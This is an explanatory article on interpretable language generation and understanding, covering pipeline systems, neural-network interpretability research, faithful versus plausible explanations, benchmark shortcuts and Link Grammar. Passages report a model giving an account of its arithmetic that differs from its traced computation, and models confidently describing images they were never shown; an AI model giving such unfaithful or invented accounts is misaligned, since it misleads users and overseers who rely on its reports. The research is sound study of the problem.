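# Interpretable Natural Language Generation and Understanding

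## What interpretable language generation and understanding mean

Natural language understanding is the branch of computing that turns text into something a program can act on, such as a label, an analysis of a sentence's grammar or a query to a database. Natural language generation produces text from data, from a set of words or from other text. A language system is interpretable when a person can follow how it reads or writes, check the steps, and correct any that are wrong. A system that answers well is still not interpretable if nobody can inspect how it produces its answers.

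In *Natural Language Generation Using Link Grammar for General Conversational Intelligence*, Ramesh and Kolonin (2021) describe a question-answering pipeline with four steps. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A parser works out the grammatical structure of the question. Semantic interpretation then extracts what the question is about and how its parts relate, in this case that Dallas is in some state and that state has a capital. Query execution uses those relations to find the answer, and surface realisation arranges the resulting words into a grammatical sentence, such as "The capital of Texas is Austin." Ramesh and Kolonin count the first two steps as comprehension and the last two as generation.

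If such a program wrongly answers "Houston", an engineer can stop it after each step and inspect the result to find what to repair. The program may have written a query for the state's largest city, or the query may have been correct and the database may contain a bad row.

### Inside a neural language model

Neural language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, answer the same question without any such division of labour. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and outputs one new token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Inside the model, the text exists only as long lists of numbers that pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer, a design in which attention layers move information between token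 positions. Other layers process the information at each position with collections of neurons, units that each output a single number. Nobody writes a rule about Texas into the model. Training on a huge body of text adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next token, and the model acquires a procedure for answering questions about state capitals as a by-product.

Anyone who has the model can print every one of those numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. A neuron is typically polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things with no obvious connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

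Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The imitation has 30 million "features", units that are rarely active and often match a concept a person can name. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". In the imitation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". To check that the original model works this way too, the researchers intervened in it directly. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and swapping the Texas features for California ones made it output "Sacramento".

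The model does perform a real lookup step, alongside a shortcut that skips it. But seeing this one step of one answer took a great deal of apparatus. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how hard neurons are to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image model fires for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The article also reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2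 XL in 2023, and now says about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a compatible result by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

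This is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret a network, but it does not make the computation easy to follow. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In the Hindustan Times report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture.

### Interpretable, explainable, transparent

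Authors do not use these terms consistently, but roughly, a system is transparent if its mechanism is open to view, interpretable if a person can understand its mechanism, and explainable if someone or something can give an understandable account of its outputs.

Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, treat interpretability and explainability as overlapping categories within the broader category of transparency. In their view, a system can be interpretable without giving any explanations, because a person can read it directly. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds no consensus and sorts the literature into three camps. The first holds that interpretability comes first, since a model with transparent internals can explain its outputs by default. The second holds the reverse, that explainable models are interpretable but some interpretable models yield no valid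 explanation. The third uses the two terms interchangeably.

Practitioners are no more consistent. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities. Seven said interpretability and explainability were interchangeable. Yet ten tied interpretability to a model's inner workings and ten tied explainability to its outputs, so at least two of the seven also distinguished between the terms. The sample is tiny, but the majority usage is close to the rough definitions above.

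Ramesh and Kolonin make a similar but stricter distinction. For them, explainable AI makes a system's results understandable to people, while interpretable AI also requires the model to be understandable. Applying this to language, they say interpretable language processing should make it possible to acquire a language, comprehend texts and produce texts, all "in a reasonable and transparent way". Aigents, the software project behind an initiative on the subject, uses the same definition and lists a workshop on the subject for every year from 2021 to 2025.

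Acquisition is the unusual item in that list because it extends the demand for interpretability from the finished system to how the system learned its language. Ramesh and Kolonin are thinking of programs that infer a grammar from unlabelled text and store it in a form people can read and edit. A chatbot that answers "Austin" and adds "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be explainable in their sense, but it would be interpretable only if a person could also follow how it produced both the answer and the explanation.

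*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the question of how much a person has to understand into three parts. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation for a given input by hand in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the learning procedure, for example by proving that training will always converge to one solution.

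Looking up Dallas in a table of cities and states is simulatable. A grammar with a thousand rules may be decomposable, because each rule is clear when read alone, but not simulatable, because the whole grammar is too big for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Zhong adds that understanding depends on the observer. A linguist may find a grammar file readable when the person who asked about Dallas does not.

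### Faithful and plausible explanations

The chatbot's extra sentence about Texas might be a good explanation of the answer but a false account of how the model reached it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, separates these two qualities. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

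A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the computation, they found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The researchers suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

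A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. A system could highlight words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answer, but choose random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but they would still learn nothing from them about how the system decided.

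Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary by method, model, task and input. They reason that an explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. This seems right for any summary of a large network, but it applies less when the user sees exactly what the machine executes. If a database runs the query shown to the user, the query describes that step completely, even if the steps before and after it remain hidden.

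### Explanation after the fact and interpretability by design

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Lipton points out that people explain their own decisions in roughly this way. Their explanations can be useful even though nobody can read the mechanism in their brains. The alternative is interpretability by design, in which the builders make the computation itself readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on interpretability by design under five design principles. It distinguishes this work from post-hoc explanation by requiring that the interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output.

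Two versions of the Dallas program could show the user identical screens, both displaying the query "capital of the state containing Dallas", but compute the answer differently. In the first, the database runs the query, so changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes the answer to Sacramento. In the second, a neural model produces the answer and a separate component drafts a query to show the user. Editing that query doesn't change the answer because the query was never part of the computation.

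Some systems fall in between. A designer may route the answer through a slot that holds the name of the state, then add an unlabelled side channel because accuracy dropped without it. Information about Texas can then reach the answer by either route, so correcting the slot may have only part of the expected effect. Gao and colleagues still class such hybrids as interpretable by design, although the explanation matches the computation less closely.

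Lindsey and colleagues also changed an output by changing a component, when they swapped Texas for California, but their method is post-hoc because they found the component afterwards, using an imitation of the model. Gao and colleagues classify such causal experiments as post-hoc too. They grant that these experiments are more faithful than most post-hoc methods, but say the results are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model. Moreover, every neuron in an ordinary network is part of the computation, whether or not anyone can read it. Being on the critical path is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the component must also mean what its reader takes it to mean. If Cammarata is right about neurons, ordinary networks already partly meet both conditions, although nobody designed them to be read.

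Attention weights illustrate how the second condition can fail. A network uses these scores to draw more on some tokens than on others. Researchers took them for a built-in explanation of which words mattered, until several studies cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified by the same standards as post-hoc methods. Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no widely accepted definition or measure for doing this.

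### Rules, intermediate steps and sources

Someone who asks how the system produced the Dallas answer might want to know the general rules it follows, the intermediate representation it built in this case, or the source of this particular output. They can know one of these without knowing the others.

Ramesh and Kolonin's sentence generator uses the readable rules of Link Grammar, a dictionary that lists how each word may connect to words on its left and right. A person can look up why any sentence it produces is grammatical. But given the words of "The cat caught a mouse", it also produces "The mouse caught a cat", because the rules allow both. They could also allow "Dallas contains Texas". The grammar doesn't record which fact a sentence was supposed to express or where that fact came from.

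In the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, researchers identified an intermediate representation, the Texas step, well enough to replace it. They did not find a general rule the model uses to get from states to capitals, or the training text from which it learned that Austin is the capital of Texas.

A third system might print only the database record behind its answer. The user can then check the fact, which is often all they need, but they may not be able to tell whether the system understood the question. There is also a Dallas in Georgia, and a program that chose that one would answer "Atlanta" and cite an accurate record about Georgia's capital. Showing the intermediate step, "state: Georgia", would reveal the misreading.

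Another kind of source is the input, specifically the words in the question that most affected the answer. Practitioners mostly look at this kind of source. All 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used methods that alter the words of an input and measure how the prediction changes. Eleven said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals.

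## Interpretability and accuracy as separate requirements

Anyone who commissions a language system can require correct outputs and a way for people to see how the system produces them. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other, so a specification has to state both and give each its own test.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs match the known answers in a test set. Measuring it requires no information about how the system works, so the same test applies to a page of rules and to a network with billions of parameters.

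Interpretability is a relation between a system, a person and a question that the person must answer. The requirement "the system shall be interpretable" can't be tested until it specifies the person and the question, as in "a clerk can tell, from what the system displays, which words made it mark a message as urgent". Lipton infers from the demand for interpretability that buyers care about something the accuracy score leaves out. For instance, a hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as productive, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to maximise.

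### Two classifiers with the same score

In an invented example, a housing association sorts tenants' messages into urgent and routine repairs. Its test set has 500 messages of each kind, and each of its two classifiers labels 900 of the 1,000 correctly.

The hazard classifier uses words about the problem itself, such as "gas", "flooding" and "heating", while the forwarding classifier uses only the word "forwarded". The association's night desk forwards its messages to the repairs team, and most people who write at night have an emergency. In the test set, the word appears in 450 of the urgent messages and 50 of the routine ones. The forwarding classifier labels a message urgent if it contains the word and routine otherwise, so it gets 450 urgent and 450 routine messages right.

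Then the association changes its email software, and the word "forwarded" disappears.

| Invented results | Hazard classifier | Forwarding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original messages | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy without the word "forwarded" | 90% | 50% |
| Urgent messages caught without the word | 450 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The forwarding classifier now labels every message routine, including reports of gas leaks. An inspector could have predicted this failure. If the classifier is a list of weighted words, the inspector can see that "forwarded" has a large weight and "gas" has a weight near zero. The inspector only needs to know that "forwarded" has nothing to do with repairs, not that the email software will change. If the classifier is an unreadable network, an inspector who already suspects the word can delete it from a few messages and see the labels change. Counting words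 in the training data would raise that suspicion but not confirm it, since the hazard classifier could have learned from the same data without relying on the word.

A system could have a single rule that a message is urgent if it contains "leak". If 150 of the 500 urgent messages and 50 of the 500 routine ones contain the word, the rule classifies 150 + 450 = 600 messages correctly, or 60%. Any tenant could predict how the system would classify their message, but it would miss 350 of the urgent messages. Reading the rule shows why it fails and what to add, but doesn't make its answers more accurate.

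Lipton recounts a case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was correct in the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, the same patients would have received less of it. A test set drawn from the same records could not reveal the problem, because the pattern held there too.

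### How language models came to score well through shortcuts

A cue like "forwarded" is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, that accompanies the label in the data but isn't relevant to the task. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed premises to online workers, who wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

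In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although it had no premises to infer from, the classifier labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with 34% to 35% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses followed patterns. They often contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", and wrote sentences that followed from it by using vaguer terms, such as "animals" for "dogs". One of the strongest systems of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The system had therefore learned more than the workers' patterns, but its overall score overstated how well it could make inferences.

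In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for shortcuts they suspected models were using. One was to assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. This gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one for "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not. The MultiNLI training data contained 2,158 examples that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it.

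Their test, HANS, includes thousands of cases in which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Four models with high MultiNLI scores mostly got under 10% of these right, while random guessing would get 50%. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

### What tests from 2025 and 2026 show

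Newer models are far more capable, but researchers keep finding shortcuts in them, or at least in the tests used to grade them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) questions about pictures without providing the pictures. On six widely used benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in confident detail.

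The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing an X-ray, it outperformed the leading models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a reader who checked the score and those explanations would have found nothing wrong.

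This is strong evidence that the benchmarks are flawed, but weaker evidence about the models, because a model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one. Random guessing also earns some marks on a multiple-choice test, which inflates the percentage of the score that models keep without images.

A high score without the expected input is not always a problem. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice item with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a bad shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question, which *BenchMarker* treats as much less worrying.

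Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a language model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answers "France", apparently because the nonsense has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" Their controlled experiment is better evidence that models rely on sentence patterns, since a person forced to answer the nonsense question might also say "France". They trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% when the same facts were in another subject's pattern.

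Because the researchers planted that correlation, the experiment shows what models can learn but not how often they learn it in ordinary training. Shaib and colleagues found signs of the same behavior in existing models, including GPT-4o, but the effect varied by model. In one sentiment test that swapped in synonyms, a borrowed sentence pattern cut OLMo-2's accuracy from 85% to 48% but did not change Llama-4-Maverick's.

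*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced meaningful nouns in questions about cause and effect with placeholders, so that "smoking" became "X1". Nine large open-weight models lost an average of 29.6 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark and 18.0 on another. But those two benchmarks rely on common sense, and even a person could not say whether X1 would break if it fell on X2. A third benchmark, CLadder, is a fairer test because each question states the probabilities needed to answer it, and there the same models lost 6.7 points on questions about interventions. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and Yu and Zhou did not test the strongest closed models.

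The reliance on word overlap seen with HANS may also persist. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, tended to do worse on inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences shared fewer words. This is only a correlation, and pairs with less overlap may be harder in other ways.

Test scores can also be too low. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. GPT-5.6-Sol solved over 90% of the corrected questions in each set within four attempts. The benchmarks had substantially understated what the models could do. A specifier who relies on a published score should ask whether the answer key is right, as well as what else could have produced the correct answers.

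### Equally accurate models can work differently

The hazard and forwarding classifiers illustrate the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy is within some chosen distance of the best. If $F$ is the collection of models under consideration, $f^*$ the most accurate of them and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, then

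$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Both housing classifiers have an error of 10%, so any such set that contains one contains the other. The score does not show which explanation, "it looks for hazards" or "it looks for forwarded mail", describes the model the association has installed.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows this with real classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes possible shortcuts as short true-or-false programs, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate portions of the data. A language model then edits sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the correct answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

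They found ten such patterns in MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them. RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive training, relied on six, although both learned the task from the same data. Neither used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it raised the odds of the associated label tenfold. In film reviews, where words like "awful" are legitimate evidence of the writer's opinion, the method tested 13 patterns and flagged none as shortcuts.

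The housing inspector needed a readable list of suspect words and a check on whether the classifier uses them, and this method comes close to providing both. It cannot find a shortcut that nobody can write as a short program, such as a bias towards a certain style. It can also overstate the effect of each pattern, because an edit often removes several at once. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it on small, older classifiers.

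Developers can also remove a shortcut without making the model interpretable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that favours cues whose relation to the label stays the same across data sources. In the housing example, that would mean training on messages from the day desk and the night desk and penalising "forwarded" because it predicts urgency differently in each. The method rejected shortcuts in controlled tests, though it needed careful adjustment to avoid harming meaningful cues. A classifier trained this way might be much more reliable and still give the repairs team no way to understand its decisions.

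### The argument over a trade-off

Rudin argues from the Rashomon effect that if the data permit a large and varied set of accurate models, that set probably contains an interpretable one. She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should look for that model before they settle for a black box and a separate explanation.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its workings are a trade secret. A learning algorithm found a list of three rules that has similar error rates on data from one Florida county. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently,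 a form with 130 entries contains at least one error about 73% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{130}$).

The three rules match COMPAS, which shows that the extra 127 or so factors added little or no accuracy. A defendant could also see and contest the rules on age and sex. But matching COMPAS doesn't make the rules fair, or good enough to decide someone's bail.

Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Like the two housing classifiers, the copy and the original can produce similar outputs for different reasons.

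Rudin's claim that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth is mainly about structured data, such as a table with columns for age and prior offences. It may not fully carry over to text, which doesn't come in meaningful columns. But Rudin also points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks, so raw data need not rule out an interpretable design.

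Surdeanu's (2020) talk *Our Quest for Interpretable Natural Language Processing* provides some evidence from language, using programs that extract biochemical events from research papers. Surdeanu's group trained a statistical classifier, turned its features into readable rules and rounded their weights into small whole-number votes. This conversion lowered accuracy. Two linguists then had about an hour to improve the rules without seeing the training data. Their 22 recommendations, such as making the rules tolerate common parsing errors, recovered almost all the loss. This is one narrow task with an older kind of classifier, and the resulting rule set was still large. But supporting Rudin's position requires this kind of evidence, in which a serious attempt at a readable model is compared with the best unreadable one on the same task. Repeated failures by skilled teams would count against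 Rudin's position.

Lipton doubts that "interpretable" names a single property that could be traded for accuracy. To match a neural network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered input features. Its arithmetic stays simple, but the inputs no longer mean much to a reader. Even when the inputs are meaningful, the weights can mislead. The weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so a positive weight does not show that vaccination raises the risk. The evidence for Lipton's view is cases like these, in which a system becomes easier to understand in one way and harder in another. The doubt would matter less if different measures of interpretability rose and fell together across many systems. Until that is shown, researchers should specify in what sense they call a system interpretable.

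Others hold that constraints reduce capability. The mathematical argument for this is that readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model cannot have a lower training error than the best model overall. The two errors may still be equal if some readable model is among the best, and a constraint can even help on new data by ruling out shortcuts. Rudin's claim is, in effect, that the readable subset usually overlaps the Rashomon set.

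Gao and colleagues write that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy used to be severe in language processing, because interpretable models weren't powerful enough for complex tasks. They think recent designs show that it can be avoided, but they list a drawback for each type, such as the information lost when a prediction may use only predefined concepts. The right test is to compare models with and without the interpretability constraint at several sizes, given the same data and computing power. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and report a small loss in performance that stays fixed as models grow.

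A further view is that testing and reliability matter more than understanding. Lipton points out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Insisting on transparency merely to reassure doctors could also keep a better diagnostic system from their patients. Research on shortcuts gives this view some support. Gururangan, McCoy, Asadi and their colleagues all used cleverly designed tests to expose problems, without having to examine a network's internals.

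But each of those tests came after the models already had high scores, and someone had to think of it. The housing association could have deleted "forwarded" from its test messages only if it had suspected the word. Researchers could help settle this dispute by giving one team a budget for testing and another the same budget for inspection, then comparing the faults each finds before deployment. If inspection rarely found faults that the tests had missed, it would be hard to justify giving up accuracy for it.

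### What the specifier has to decide

The first decision is who will inspect the system. Surdeanu's linguists could repair grammatical rules because they knew grammar, but Surdeanu notes that a medical researcher on the same project could not be expected to repair a statistical classifier. The housing association's inspector might be a repairs supervisor who knows what a dangerous boiler sounds like but has never trained a model.

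The specifier then has to write down the question. A display of the deciding words may answer "Why did the system call this message routine?" because that question concerns one output. "Does the system ever use the tenant's name?" concerns every possible output, so no number of single-message displays can fully answer it. Answering it requires a readable model or a systematic test with the names changed. To answer "What should we change to stop this mistake?", the supervisor also needs a part of the system to edit.

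The time users have also matters. Two linguists revised a set of rules in an hour, but a supervisor with a queue of night-time messages may have two minutes for each doubtful one, so a display that takes ten minutes to read would not work.

With these settled, the association can write both targets as checkable requirements. With invented figures, they might read: "On 1,000 new messages, half of them urgent, the classifier catches at least 440 of the urgent ones and wrongly flags at most 60 of the others. It still meets both limits after testers delete any one word that does not describe a fault. Given a message and the system's display, a supervisor can correctly predict within two minutes, nine times in ten, whether removing a particular word would change the label." Only a trial with real supervisors can show whether the system meets the last requirement.

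These numbers should be stricter when mistakes do more harm. A missed gas leak is much worse than an unnecessary visit from a plumber, so the invented specification sets a separate limit for each error. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. If the system only sorted messages into folders for staff who read all of them anyway, the association might reasonably drop the interpretability target.

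That leaves the acceptable loss of accuracy. Rudin describes learning algorithms that make this choice explicit by minimising

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

where size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. A rule about hot water that fixed 8 of 1,000 training messages would stay out, and one that fixed 12 would go in.

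The association can use its own figures to work out a rough limit on the risk it should accept from an unreadable classifier. Suppose a readable classifier gets 88% right, and an unreadable one gets 90% but has some probability $q$ of relying on a shortcut that will break and cut its accuracy to 50%. The unreadable classifier's expected accuracy is $90 - 40q$ percent, which equals 88% when $q$ is 0.05. If the association thinks $q$ is above 0.05, the readable classifier is the better choice even on accuracy alone, assuming that inspection would catch the shortcut. Good tests lower $q$, which strengthens the case for the unreadable classifier. Weighting missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms would change the limit.

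To weigh accuracy against interpretability, a buyer needs to know how accurate an interpretable model would be, and sellers of black boxes seldom have a reason to find out. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

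## Reading and writing with an explicit grammar

One way to make a language system readable is to keep its grammar in a dictionary that people can open and edit. Sleator and Temperley (1991) designed a notation for such dictionaries in *Parsing English with a Link Grammar*. They used it to analyse sentences, and other researchers later used it to generate sentences.

### How Link Grammar works

In a Link Grammar, every word carries connectors. A connector has a type, written as a capital letter, and a sign that gives its direction. A plus means the word's partner must be somewhere to the right, and a minus means it must be to the left. D links join a determiner such as "the" to its noun, S links join a subject to its verb, and O links join a verb to its object. This dictionary of five words is enough to analyse "The cat caught a mouse":

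| Words | Connectors |
|---|---|
| the, a | D+ |
| cat, mouse | D- & (O- or S+) |
| caught | S- & O+ |

The symbol "&" means the word must use both connectors, and "or" means it must use exactly one. A *disjunct* is one legal set of connectors for a word. "Cat" has two disjuncts: D- with S+ when it is a subject, and D- with O- when it is an object. Each word in a sentence must use one of its disjuncts, and every connector in that disjunct must have a partner.

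The verb is a good place to start the analysis. "Caught" has only one disjunct, which requires a subject on its left and an object on its right. The only noun on the left is "cat", so "cat" must be the subject, and "mouse" must be the object. Each noun also requires a determiner to its left, so "the" links to "cat" and "a" links to "mouse". Every connector now has a partner:

```
                +-------O-------+
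+---D---+---S---+       +---D---+
|       |       |       |       |
the     cat     caught  a       mouse
```

Sleator and Temperley also require that the links not cross when drawn above the sentence, and that together they connect all the words. Connectors that come earlier in a dictionary entry must link to nearer words. The entry for "mouse" has D- before O-, so its determiner must be closer to it than its verb is.

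These conditions rule out "The a cat caught mouse". If "the" links to "cat" and "a" to "mouse", the links cross. If "a" links to "cat" and "the" to "mouse", no links cross, but "mouse" is farther from its determiner than from its verb. This dictionary accepts four of the 120 possible orders of the five words, because either noun can be the subject and either determiner can go with it.

The English dictionary of 1991 had about 700 definitions. Lowercase letters made the connector types more precise, so that a singular subject (Ss) could not link to a plural verb (Sp). The dictionary alone doesn't explain every decision the parser makes, because some constructions did not fit the scheme well. In "Danny and Davy wrote and debugged a program", both names should link to both verbs, but those links would cross, so Sleator and Temperley devised a separate procedure for "and". They also added a post-processor,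 a program that checks the finished links, to accept "It is likely that John will go" and reject "The cat is likely that John will go".

### Is the full dictionary readable?

The English database that Ramesh and Kolonin used in 2021 has about 1,430 rules covering 86,863 word forms. They call Link Grammar "comprehensible in itself", but had trouble following it at first.

The dictionary's writers save space with macros, single symbols that stand for long expressions and may contain other macros. In a 2020 thread on the Link Grammar mailing list, Kolonin said he had tried and failed to trace the macros by eye from the word "mom" to the connector that joins it to a verb. Ramesh was also puzzled, because the parser had joined "mom" to "is" with a link labelled Ss*s, but the entry for "is" contained no such connector. The 1991 matching rule explains this link. An asterisk or an unfilled place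 matches any lowercase letter, so the plain Ss- on "is" fits the Ss*s+ on "mom".

So a reader has to know the matching rules and expand the macros before an entry makes sense. The program Ramesh later wrote can help by printing all the disjuncts of any word. OpenCog's *link-grammar* (2014), the maintained version of the parser, prints the disjunct assigned to each word in a given sentence. This disjunct works as a very precise part of speech, and would show whether the parser treated "saw" as a verb or a noun.

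The parser also finds every legal analysis of a sentence, and there can be many. OpenCog's documentation shows 348 analyses of a seven-unit Thai sentence about Christmas falling on 25 December. The software ranks analyses partly by numbers attached to the disjuncts, called costs, which very roughly represent how unusual each use of a word is. To understand why the parser ranked one analysis above another, a person has to look at these numbers as well as the rules.

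### Learning a grammar from unlabelled text

Experts have to write such dictionaries by hand, so most languages don't have one. In *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus* (2014), Linas Vepstas and Ben Goertzel proposed having a program infer the grammar from ordinary text that nobody had marked up. The idea grew out of their work on OpenCog, an open-source AI platform, and became a project at the SingularityNET Foundation under Goertzel and Anton Kolonin.

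Vepstas (2021), in *Explainable Patterns*, describes the method in steps. The program first counts how often words occur together and computes an attraction score for each ordered pair:

$$\text{attraction}(w,u) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,u)}{P(w,*)\,P(*,u)}$$

Here $P(w,u)$ is the share of all pairs that consist of $w$ followed by $u$, $P(w,*)$ is the share with $w$ first, and $P(*,u)$ is the share with $u$ second. Suppose 1% of pairs begin with "caught" and 1% end with "mouse". If the words were unrelated, 0.01% of pairs would be "caught … mouse". If the actual share is 0.08%, the pair is eight times as common as it would be by chance, and its attraction is 3.

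Next, the program connects the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total attraction. It then cuts every link in half, leaving each word with connectors that name the words it was linked to. In "Kevin threw the ball", "ball" might get one connector for "the" and another for "threw". Finally, the program groups words that have similar connectors and gives each group the disjuncts that most of its members share.

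The mailing-list thread includes some rules that the project learned from a small test corpus. One class, labelled AB, contains "child", "food", "human", "parent" and "tool". One of its disjuncts is AHAB- & ARAB-, where AH is the class of "a" and AR is the class of "is". Someone who knows the notation can work out that a word like "human" may follow "is a". The program doesn't label such words as nouns, but people can inspect and correct its rule.

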